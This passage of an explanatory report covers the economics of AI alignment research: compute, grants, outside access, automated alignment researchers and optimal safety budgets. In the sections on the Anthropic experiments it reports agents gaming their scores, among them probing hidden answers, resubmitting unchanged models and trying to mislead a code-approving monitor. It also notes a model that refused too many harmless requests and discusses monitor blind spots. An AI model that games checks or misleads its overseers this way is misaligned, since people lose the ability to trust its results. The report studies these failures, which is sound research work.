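If research compute quadrupled, as Anthropic's total compute spending did, this alone would make progress 1.87 times as fast. If AI tools also quadrupled effective labour, progress would be four times as fast, compared with 2.1 times from the labour alone. The share credited to AI depends on whether we count the compute that a lab buys because it has the tools, as with Griliches's two ways of counting the effect of a dollar. Tadepalli's formula also assumes that σ is 1, so it can't be used to judge whether Whitfill and Wu's high or low estimate is closer to the truth, though he says his main conclusion doesn't depend on the exact formula.

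### What this means for alignment

The two estimates imply very different responses to the recent 30 percent rise in chip prices. If σ is 2.58, a nonprofit should cut compute per researcher by about half and rely more on careful design. If σ is zero, it should keep compute per researcher the same and accept the higher cost.

If researchers and compute are complements, a small nonprofit with good researchers and few chips should buy chips. A lab with a million chips and a small alignment team might gain more from hiring, if the team can use the lab's compute.

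But σ may matter less for alignment than whether results from small models carry over to large ones. If experiments at a thousandth of full scale give the right answer, a team can run 1,000 of them with the compute for one full-scale experiment. All 1,000 could be misleading if the behaviour appears only in the most capable models. A team could test whether a particular result carries over by repeating the experiment on open models of increasing size, although the trend might not hold at the frontier.

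Much alignment research also tests finished models instead of training new ones. This uses far less compute than a full-scale training run, so neither of Whitfill and Wu's measures fits it well. The model itself may be the input that researchers can't replace. Gan simply assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, so doubling a 5 percent safety share speeds up learning by only a fifth.

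### What should outsiders work on?

OpenAI says it funds outside research because labs aren't the best place for every kind of alignment work. Labs can study frontier models with large amounts of compute, which independent researchers often can't do. But OpenAI doesn't think labs necessarily have an advantage in theoretical and other exploratory research. Today's methods might also fail on more capable systems, and the field would then need ideas from outside the labs' own research plans.

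This is a good argument for funding theorists, but it is also convenient for OpenAI, which can support outside research without giving anyone more access to its models. The company's $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project equals about four hours of its average cloud spending in 2025.

The main objection is that outsiders without access may study the wrong systems. A monitor that works well on an open model could fail on a newer closed one that writes down less of its reasoning. Outsiders would learn about the failure only after the lab released the model, and might never learn about it if the lab used the model only internally.

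How much it matters to lack access to frontier models depends on the research question. Open models such as DeepSeek's are not too far behind in quality, according to Epoch AI. If they trail by six months, an outside study of how training creates bad behaviour may lose little of its value, but a test of whether the newest agent is safe to use would come too late. For some questions, an open model is the right system to study. For example, testing whether safeguards survive when users retrain a model requires models that users can retrain.

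Labs can also let outsiders work inside the company. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the share of compute used for safety. This could solve the access problem for a few organisations, but it won't help a graduate student with a good idea. The evaluators would also depend on a company that could withdraw their access.

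Outside evaluators also learn from conversations with lab staff, which can be contentious. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers rejected this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR, an outside evaluator, was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it.

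The three also said in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If so, evaluators may now hear less from OpenAI's staff, even with the same formal access. Staff who handle sensitive information properly have nothing to fear if OpenAI is right, but they may still become more cautious until they know exactly what is allowed.

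### Compute credits

Several organisations now give researchers compute directly. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training open models. One suggested project is to train a model in defensive cybersecurity skills and measure how much this helps defenders and attackers. Another is to remove hazardous information from training data, then test what dangerous abilities a model can still learn from the rest. At $16,000 per chip per year, $50,000 would rent about three chips for a year, which is enough for many small experiments but far too little to train a frontier model.

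Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, a programme with hubs in San Francisco and Berlin, lets applicants request money, office space and compute in any combination. Grants typically range from $30,000 to $100,000, and the institute prefers projects that use AI to automate their work over those with large teams. The programme also covers subjects such as nanotechnology, so only some of its compute will go to alignment. The Alignment Project also offers its grantees optional compute.

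Credits can cost the donor less than their face value, especially if some of its chips would otherwise be idle. They are worth as much as cash to a researcher who had already planned to pay for the same service, but much less to someone who can't pay the rent. Credits may also steer researchers towards questions that suit the donor's service, which in Tinker's case means questions about open models.

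Nobody seems to have measured how much extra research these schemes produce. Thinking Machines Lab launched its grants only in August 2026, and Foresight's latest applications closed at the end of October, with review expected to take about three months. Donors could measure the effect by choosing among similar applicants by lottery, which would be especially easy with credits because they can be offered in equal amounts. Applicants who lost could receive the same credits a year later, so donors could see what a year of extra compute achieved without permanently turning anyone away.

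## Can money buy alignment research by running AI researchers?

If AI agents can do alignment research, a funder can buy more of it by renting computers, without waiting years for new researchers to train. Anthropic tested this twice in 2026 with automated alignment researchers, AI agents that propose, run and analyse alignment experiments with little human help. The agents made large gains very cheaply on problems that could be scored automatically. There is much less evidence on research that can't be scored this way, and it is less encouraging.

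### A weak teacher and a strong student

The first experiment, in April, used a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. Nobody can test that directly yet, so researchers have a weak model, standing in for people, supervise a stronger one.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. In the main task, a model sees two chatbot answers and predicts which one people prefer. The teacher labels a set of training examples, often wrongly, and the student learns from those labels. The aim is to make the student as good as it would have been with correct labels. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

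PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60 percent of the time, and the student would be right 80 percent of the time if it had learned from correct labels. If the student reaches 65 percent with the teacher's labels, the PGR is 5/20, or 0.25.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. They then started nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own workspace, the code for the human-tuned methods, a forum for sharing findings, and a server that returned a PGR for any predictions the agent submitted. After five days and 800 agent-hours, the agents' best PGR was 0.97. The run cost about $18,000, including compute, or $22 per agent-hour.

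The progress curve plots the best score so far against total agent-hours. At first, the agents' methods became more complicated as the score rose. Later the score kept rising while complexity hardly changed, so the agents weren't improving just by making their methods more complicated. One method with a PGR of 0.93 searched the student's internal activity for a pattern that separates better answers from worse ones, then gave more weight to the teacher's labels that agreed with that pattern.

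The 0.97 probably overstates the agents' performance somewhat, because they could submit predictions as often as they liked. Some trained many versions of a model and kept the one that happened to score highest. Agents also worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. On a mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. The researchers disqualified the cheating they found, but they had not predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones to get around their patches.

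### Nine agents with the same idea

The duplication effect is a particular worry here because copies of one model are likely to have the same first idea. Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents. Each agent on the first team got a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data, while the second team got no direction. The directed team improved faster and finished higher, although the undirected team still reached almost three times the human PGR.

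The researchers measured variety by sorting the agents' ideas into eleven families and calculating the entropy of the mix. Entropy is 0 bits if every agent is working on the same family and 3 bits if the agents are spread evenly over eight families. The undirected agents soon converged on a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions.

Adding a sentence of instruction is a very cheap way to reduce duplication, if it works. But the comparison had only one team of each kind, so luck could explain some of the difference. The August experiment tested a similar idea with seven runs of each kind and found no lasting benefit. Teams that started from five different human ideas had slightly more variety at first than teams that shared one (1.9 bits against 1.5), but the advantage disappeared within about 20 attempts, and they didn't get better results.

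The forum may cause some of this convergence, because agents can see which method is working best and copy it. It also seems to save work. When the August researchers removed the forum in a single run, the agents closed 17 percent of the gap they were working on instead of 23 percent. To estimate λ for AI researchers, someone could run teams of 1, 5 and 25 agents on the same problem for the same number of days, and repeat each run several times.

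More detailed management made the agents less effective. Those that had to follow a fixed sequence of steps did worse than those that could run a small test first and drop a bad idea early.

### Did the methods work elsewhere?

The agents developed their methods on chat data, and the researchers then tested the two best on mathematics and coding. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still about double the human baseline. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding. It relied on the student's own first guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

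Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. The score improved by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report it was a different method, with a PGR of 0.78. That method corrects the teacher's labels using the student's own tendencies, which were too weak on the production data to help. It is therefore still unknown whether the 0.97 method works at full scale. The $18,000 bought a very good method for one pair of small models, and adapting it to a product would cost extra and require a lab's cooperation.

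### Ten alignment failures

The August experiment, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), was broader. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, with five agents spending up to 48 hours on each. An agent read the literature, wrote a short paper describing a training method, and submitted its code for approval to a monitor, which was another copy of Claude. The agent then had about 30 minutes on one chip to train the model.

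Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated:

safety gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The overall result is the geometric mean of these fractions, so a poor result on one benchmark lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. If a method closes 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 1 percent on a third, the ordinary average is 54 percent and the geometric mean is 19 percent.

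| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed | Methods tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal | 96% | 44 |
| Deception | Says what it knows is false, under pressure | 82% | 163 |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | 79% | 151 |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% | 152 |
| Social bias | Writes differently about different groups | 60% | 170 |
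| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information | 57% | 209 |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful actions for an advantage | 41% | 162 |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% | 200 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Sounds confident when it doesn't know | 39% | 188 |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's opinion | 26% | 221 |

These percentages aren't comparable with the PGR. A PGR of 1 means the student does as well as it does when trained on correct labels, but a perfect benchmark score may be impossible for such a small model. So closing 26 percent of the gap on sycophancy could be most of the improvement possible.

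The gains carried over reasonably well. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and on nearly all tests with Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in conversation. But the largest model in these transfer tests had 14 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about frontier models.

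The gains carried over only because people had chosen a varied set of benchmarks. When one team worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark, its best method closed 71 percent of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2 percent of the gap in one case and widened it by 12 percent in the other. A funder who saw only the first score would have thought the run a great success.

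Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but the check was loose because a method failed only if a score fell by roughly 11 to 13 points. The instruction-following score fell for all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be noise, but if they all were, the chance of seeing ten out of ten would be about one in a thousand, or somewhat higher because the tests aren't fully independent. Some of the safety gain probably came with a loss of capability. Another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), says more cautiously that the methods "largely" preserve capability.

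### The comparison with human researchers

The August experiment also included 28 people who had at least a year of experience in technical AI safety and had each written a paper on one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to propose a training method. Chen and colleagues implemented the resulting 30 ideas, which covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

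The contest favored the agents because the human researchers couldn't run an experiment, see the score and try again, while an agent team's result was the best of about 150 attempts. Taking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result even when no method is better than the others. If 150 methods all had a true score of 40 and the measurements had a standard deviation of 5, the best measured score would be about 53. With only the four human ideas, it would be about 45.

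The agents' advantage over human researchers also depends heavily on whether one compares averages or best results. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average over several runs, while six researchers' proposals closed 20 percent on average. But the agents' best method was only 20 percent better than the best human proposal. Comparing the best results is more useful because a lab would use its best idea and discard the rest.

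Chen and colleagues gave 30 runs a human proposal as a starting point and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own. The two groups did about equally well. This suggests that paying an expert for a first idea adds little when results can be scored reliably. The agents still drew on human research, since all of them read the published literature first and mostly refined what they found there. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods used one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

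### Cheating, and a test on a stronger model

A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 agent transcripts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. Other agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or tried to mislead the monitor that approved their code. None of the winning methods came from a flagged attempt. The true rate could be higher, because the monitor was the same model as the agents and relied partly on their written reasoning. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, but warns that this may not hold for future models.

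In the most ambitious test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65 percent of the safety gap, while Anthropic's released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72 percent.

That is impressive, but it doesn't mean that 60 hours of agent work can replace a lab's alignment training. The early version had already received some alignment training. The agents also worked directly on the Petri audit that produced the final score, and the audit covers only ten failures. Anthropic calls the result roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure, but that procedure presumably has to achieve much more.

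Anthropic's staff and fellows ran both experiments, so it would help if someone else repeated them. The code for both is public. In November, *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) reused the April set-up to examine how two agents influence each other through the forum. It used stored scores because the research results weren't its subject, so it doesn't show whether another team would reach 0.97.

### What does a measured gain cost?

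Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips that trained the models. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost at most $960. That is $10 per percentage point of the gap closed on reward hacking and $37 per point on sycophancy.

In the April experiment, the human and AI attempts may have cost about the same. At $150 an hour, two people working eight hours a day for seven days would cost $16,800. The human researchers reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents then added another 0.74 with $18,000 of agent time and compute, but they had the advantage of starting from the human researchers' code.

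None of these figures includes the cost of building the tests. Suppose one researcher spent four months, or 640 hours, on the April test at $150 an hour. The project would cost $114,000, and the agents would account for only 16 percent of that. A funder could run the agents again for another $18,000, but a new problem would need a new test.

More agent time on the same test also brings quickly diminishing returns. In the August experiment, a typical team reached about 80 percent of its final score in the first quarter of its run. Quadrupling the time from that point raised the score by only 25 percent, which implies an elasticity of about 0.16. The later gains may also be worth less than they appear. On prompt injection, a model trained with one of the worst methods scored 7.8 out of 10 for misbehaviour in Petri's ratings, compared with 2.5 for the median method and 2.1 for the winning method.

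When agents study larger models, the chips can cost more than the agents. Chen and colleagues also ran twelve agents for a week on a model with 32 billion parameters and another twelve on one with 72 billion. Each agent had eight H100 chips. At $16,000 per chip per year, the chips for one run would cost about $30,000, compared with $8,000 for the agents at the earlier rate. Making the agents free would reduce the total cost by only about a fifth.

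The larger runs also show that spending money can easily raise a model's score without making the model more useful. The highest-scoring version of the 32-billion-parameter model got 48 points out of 100, but it refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed the check for excessive refusals scored 22.

### Which tasks are left for people?

Cheap AI agents can't speed up a field much if they do only some of the work. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) models research as a set of tasks, each done by a person or a machine, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) below 1.

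Suppose AI does some of the tasks at practically no cost, and the lab spends the money it saves on the remaining tasks. If those remaining tasks used to take up a share h of the budget, the most that progress per dollar can increase is a factor of:

1 / h^(1/(1 − σ))

A hypothetical alignment project spends 20 percent of its budget on choosing a problem, 20 percent on designing tests, 40 percent on proposing and running experiments, and 20 percent on checking the results.

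| What AI does for free | Share of budget left (h) | Speed-up if σ = 0 | Speed-up if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 60% | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| Experiments and checking | 40% | 2.5 times | 6.3 times |
| Everything except choosing the problem | 20% | 5 times | 25 times |

Jones cites evidence that σ is about 0.5 in the median research field, though that evidence comes from how people work together in teams. The exact value doesn't change the broader lesson that once AI runs experiments for free, making it better at them doesn't speed up research further, while automating one more task can double the speed. In practice, experiments also need compute, so they never become free.

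The Anthropic experiments mainly automated the 40 percent. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. In the August experiment, people chose the ten failures and validated each benchmark by hand, inspecting about 25 examples and 25 model responses.

Checking the agents' work can easily become the largest cost. If a team of agents produces 160 methods and an expert spends an hour checking each one, that costs $24,000, or 25 times as much as running the agents. An automatic score avoids most of this cost because the expert has to read only the best few methods instead of all of them.

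### Research without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on problems where success is a matter of judgment. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, the model that did well in Anthropic's August experiment. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and separate credits for chips. The original authors then graded the results as if they were conference submissions.

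The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible directions, then abandoned them after weak tests on small datasets. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the research. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions.

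More money wouldn't have helped much, because both agents finished with over half of their $3,000 unspent, even though they had been told to use what was left. The scarce input was the judgment to see that the work wasn't good enough. But two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions. Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the test with newer models, which may do considerably better.

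In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues worry more about bad research that looks convincing than about research that everyone recognises as bad, which does little harm. They analyse a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to align the next, and the final product is an estimate of how likely the new model is to be secretly working against its developers. Much of this work has no clear standard of success, and people make systematic errors in judging it. The estimate could therefore be badly wrong even if the agents are trying to help.

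Training agents to satisfy human reviewers could make this worse, because the mistakes that survive are the ones reviewers don't notice. Copies of a model may also share blind spots. Suppose each of five checkers misses a certain kind of mistake 20 percent of the time. All five miss it about once in 3,000 cases if their errors are independent, but once in five cases if they always miss the same ones. In the second case, the four extra checkers raise confidence in the work without catching any more mistakes.

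### Resolution's bet on theory

Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote that warning, also co-founded Resolution, the organisation that received the field's largest grant. Resolution plans to spend heavily on automated research. Its launch post says that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", and it thinks theory suits automation better than most experimental work because theory offers better ways to tell real progress from false.

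A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, while an experiment shows only how one model behaved in one situation. Checking a proof is also usually much easier than finding it. In a method called debate, AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can decide who is right. Resolution would like to prove that, with enough training and data, such a method makes unsafe behaviour tolerably rare. It doesn't expect to prove this for real neural networks, so it would prove it for an idealised training process and then try to make real training resemble that process as closely as possible.

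Combining theory with experiments gives researchers two ways to reject bad ideas. Suppose agents produce 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are good, and 5 percent of the bad ones pass experimental tests. About 50 bad ideas then survive alongside the 10 good ones. If only 5 percent of bad ideas pass a theoretical check as well, and its errors are independent of the experimental ones, two or three bad ideas survive both. Researchers then have few enough ideas left to examine each one closely.

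Resolution raises several objections to its own plan and isn't confident that automation will work in time. A valid proof can be useless if it starts from the wrong definition, such as a definition of "honesty" that lets a model mislead people with true statements, and choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. The theories will also be greatly simplified, so even a formal proof will need experiments to support it. Much of the mathematics will be informal, so a computer can't check it line by line. And the best human researchers still have better judgment than AI models about which theorems are worth proving.

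Resolution's plans reflect these doubts. It expects its early automation to resemble ordinary programming with AI agents, with people and models taking turns, and it aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. According to its grant announcement, it will run small and medium-sized experiments but no large training runs. If it can show that AI lets it explore many lines of research at once, it hopes to raise at least ten times its initial target of $100 million to $150 million.

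Not everyone at Resolution expects a large speed-up. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* introduces a group that will work on concepts, trust and the foundations of game theory. The group joined partly to use AI to speed up its research, but the post's author isn't sure how much AI will help. Much of the group's work is finding the right concepts, which a proof checker can't do.

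## How much is it worth spending?

An investment model turns estimates of returns into a budget by a simple rule: keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. The expected loss is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the damage it would do. If B is the budget, R(B) the risk that remains at that budget and L the loss in dollars, the best budget makes B + R(B) × L as small as possible. At that point:

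−R′(B) × L = 1

R′(B) is the change in risk from one more dollar. It is often easier to work with an elasticity, η (eta), the percentage by which the risk falls when the budget rises by one percent. The rule then becomes:

B = η × R(B) × L

The best budget is therefore η times the expected loss that remains. Suppose a company still expects to lose $10 million to fires, and spending 1 percent more on sprinklers would cut that loss by 0.2 percent. Then η is 0.2, and the company should be spending $2 million on sprinklers.

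For AI, people disagree about all three numbers on the right, but η has the least evidence behind it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe.

### Jones's model

The best-known attempt to calculate a budget comes from Charles Jones, the economist whose version of the idea equation appears at the start. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, imagines a society that faces a single risk of extinction from AI at the end of a period, ten years in the main case. People divide their income between consumption, c, and spending on reducing the risk, x. They choose x to maximise:

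u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × V

Here u(c) is the satisfaction they get from consumption now, δ(x) is the extinction risk, and V is the value of living on afterwards, discounted for the delay. At the best x, a little more consumption is worth exactly as much as the extra chance of survival it could have bought. Rearranging gives the share of income to spend, s:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

The last term, v, is the value of a person's remaining life divided by their yearly consumption. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million, or 180 times the average American's yearly consumption. If the risk is 1 percent and η is 0.01, s is about 1.8 percent.

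For the full model, Jones needs a curve for what money achieves. Measured in years of GDP, G, the remaining risk is:

δ₀ × [1 − m + m × (1 − ξ)^G]

δ₀ is the risk without any spending, and m is the share of that risk that money could remove. The effectiveness of spending, ξ (xi), is the fraction of the removable risk that disappears if society spends one year's GDP. In the main case, δ₀ is 1 percent, and m and ξ are both one half. Spending one year's GDP therefore cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, spending a second year's GDP cuts it to 0.625 percent, and no amount of spending cuts it below 0.5 percent.

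| Assumption | Best share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Less effective spending (ξ = 0.2) | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| More effective spending (ξ = 0.8) | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
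| Risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent, mostly those that assumed a low risk and ineffective spending. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) puts 1 percent of American GDP at over $310 billion a year. That is about 300 times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2026.

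Jones assumes throughout that spending has some given effectiveness, ξ, which is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove. He drew ξ evenly from between 0 and 0.99, which leaves only about a 1 percent chance that it is below 0.01. Anyone who seriously doubts that money helps would give such low values a much higher probability. The results are also very sensitive to ξ near the bottom of the range. When ξ is 0.2, the best share of GDP to spend is 7.2 percent, but the same equation gives zero when ξ is 0.15.

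Jones found the best share for each simulation as if society knew its assumptions were true, then averaged the answers to get 8.1 percent. A real government has to pick one budget without knowing which assumptions are true, so the average isn't a recommended budget either.

Jones wrote the paper before he joined Anthropic. He has been a paid employee there, on leave from Stanford, since 30 June 2026, according to the author's note in *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones, 2026), a Chinese translation of a later article.

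### A problem with the units

The main result in the March 2025 draft is inconsistent with the draft's own value of life, $10 million. A year's GDP is about $86,000 per American. In the main case, spending all of it lowers each person's risk of death by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth $25,000. Even the first dollar spent reduces risk by an amount worth only about 40 cents, so the optimal spending should be zero.

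The apparent cause is that the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but the cost of mitigation in ten-year periods. This overstates the value of survival relative to its cost by a factor of ten. Dividing the value of life by ten corrects this, and the main case then gives zero.

Jones's argument can still hold after the correction if the risk is higher. Because the model multiplies the risk by the value of life, a risk ten times as large exactly offsets the correction. The 15.8 percent figure is therefore correct for a starting risk of 10 percent, and the 8.3 percent figure for a risk of 5 percent. At the effectiveness assumed in the main case, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Someone who trusts those estimates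 would still arrive at a very large budget.

In computer security, Gordon and Loeb showed that, under broad assumptions, the optimal spending on protection never exceeds about 37 percent of the expected loss (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). In Jones's main case, the part of the expected loss that spending could remove is worth about 0.6 years of GDP. Applying the 37 percent limit to that amount gives at most 0.22 years of GDP, or 2.2 percent of GDP a year for ten years. The 15.8 percent figure is about seven times that limit.

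It is easy to see where the 37 percent comes from if the risk follows a curve like Jones's. Suppose the first dollar prevents z dollars of expected loss. If spending is small relative to income, the best budget, as a fraction of the removable loss, is:

ln(z) / z

This is zero when z is 1, reaches its maximum of 37 percent when z is about 2.7, and falls to 5 percent when z is 100. Very weak measures aren't worth buying, and very strong ones need little money, which is why making mitigation more effective lowered Jones's best share from 15.8 to 12.5 percent. A large budget can therefore be a sign that the available methods are mediocre.

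### Replies and related models

Economists have questioned other parts of the model. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) uses asteroids as an example of what governments pay to prevent extinction. By Chevalier's rough estimate, the US spent about $3 billion to halve a ten-year risk of 2.4 in 100,000. For 340 million Americans, that saves about 4,000 lives in expectation, at $0.75 million each. The comparable figure in Jones's model is $7.5 million.

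Chevalier considers two possible explanations, that people care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, and that they find tiny probabilities hard to judge. Countries can also leave the spending to others, since deflecting an asteroid protects everyone, and the same is true of much alignment research. The asteroid figure is therefore better evidence of how much governments will spend than of how much they should.

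Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, points out that Jones's rough calculation, which uses an elasticity of 0.01, implies spending about $1,000 per person, while the full model implies about $14,000. Part of the difference comes from the elasticity, which is 0.275 in the full model's main case, 27 times the rough guess.

Lashkari also asks whether society should plan for the worst plausible probabilities instead of the average ones. That would mean spending more if the worry is that the risk is higher than it seems, but less if the worry is that the money will achieve nothing.

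Lashkari also asks whether safety spending can be separated from AI development at all. Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, goes further and claims that the only known way to reduce the risk is to slow AI progress drastically, which won't happen because AI is too valuable. If so, safety mainly requires society to give up benefits from AI, and a research budget is the wrong thing to calculate. But automated researchers have already reduced several kinds of misbehaviour in small models without slowing AI progress, though nobody knows how much that lowers the risk of extinction.

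Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate what society would pay to completely remove the risk of extinction from AI. Even if that risk is 1 percent as soon as AI takes over and another 1 percent 50 years later, they find that people should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of their consumption every year, forever. They conclude that the world spends far too little on alignment. But this willingness to pay is only a ceiling on the budget, because research that may not work is worth less than research that is certain to remove the risk.

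### An illustrative example

Jones's curve is of little use for judging budgets close to today's. In the main case, $1 billion removes about 0.001 percent of the risk, because the curve spreads the benefits over tens of trillions of dollars. If the first few billion pay for the most promising work, they could reduce the risk by far more than that.

Suppose the risk is 10 percent at a budget of $1 billion and falls in proportion to B^(−η) as the budget B rises. These numbers are invented. The last two columns of the table use the rule from the start of this section and count only the lives of 340 million Americans, first at $10 million each and then at Chevalier's $0.75 million.

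| η | Risk at $2 billion | Cost per percentage point | Best budget at $10 million a life | Best budget at $0.75 million a life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.7% | $2.9 billion | $10.7 trillion | $910 billion |
| 0.25 | 8.4% | $0.63 billion | $8.8 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| 0.5 | 7.1% | $0.34 billion | $3.1 trillion | $550 billion |

The cost per percentage point differs by a factor of nine between the top and bottom rows, but the best budget differs by less than a factor of four. If a life is valued at $10 million, low returns even raise the best budget, because so much risk is left to remove.

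The spending figures in the trillions shouldn't be taken literally, since they assume that the same curve holds while the budget grows more than a thousandfold. The case for doubling the budget once is much stronger. If each American life is valued at $10 million, all of them together are worth $3,400 trillion, so spending another $1 billion pays for itself if it lowers the risk by 0.00003 percentage points. An η of 0.000004 would be enough to produce that reduction.

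### Other shapes of return

With logarithmic returns, which are a reasonable guess when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the budget lowers the risk by the same number of percentage points. If each doubling lowers it by only 0.1 points and a life is valued at $10 million, the best budget is $4.9 trillion, even though spending that much only lowers the risk from 10 percent to 8.8 percent. The best budget is proportional to the loss, so halving the value of a life halves the budget.

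If each doubling of spending removed a full percentage point, the risk would reach zero at about $1 trillion. The logarithmic relationship must break down at some level of spending, and the formula doesn't show where.

The rule about the last dollar fails if spending has a minimum effective scale. Suppose spending achieves nothing until the budget reaches $5 billion, when the risk drops from 10 to 8 percent. At $2 billion, the next dollar achieves nothing, so a funder following the rule would stop. Yet going from $1 billion to $5 billion costs $2 billion per percentage point, less than in the top row of the table. A funder would have to compare whole programmes instead of single dollars, and someone with only $1 billion to give would need to know whether others will provide the rest.

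If returns are zero, the best budget is zero however much is at stake, but spending can still be worthwhile when we are only unsure whether money helps. With a 50 percent chance that η is 0.25 and a 50 percent chance that it is zero, doubling the budget removes 0.8 percentage points of risk on average, compared with 1.6 if η were certainly 0.25. The cost per point rises from $0.63 billion to $1.26 billion, which is still well worth paying at the values of life used above.

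### Society's budget and a donor's choice

A government deciding how much of the economy to devote to safety is weighing it against ordinary consumption, so high stakes can justify spending even when returns are low. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even by standard cost-benefit analysis, without relying on longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future matters enormously. The economist Justin Wolfers makes a similar point about slowing AI down in *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?* (2026). He measures the possible costs and benefits in quadrillions of dollars or more, and considers a few trillion in lost investments small by comparison.

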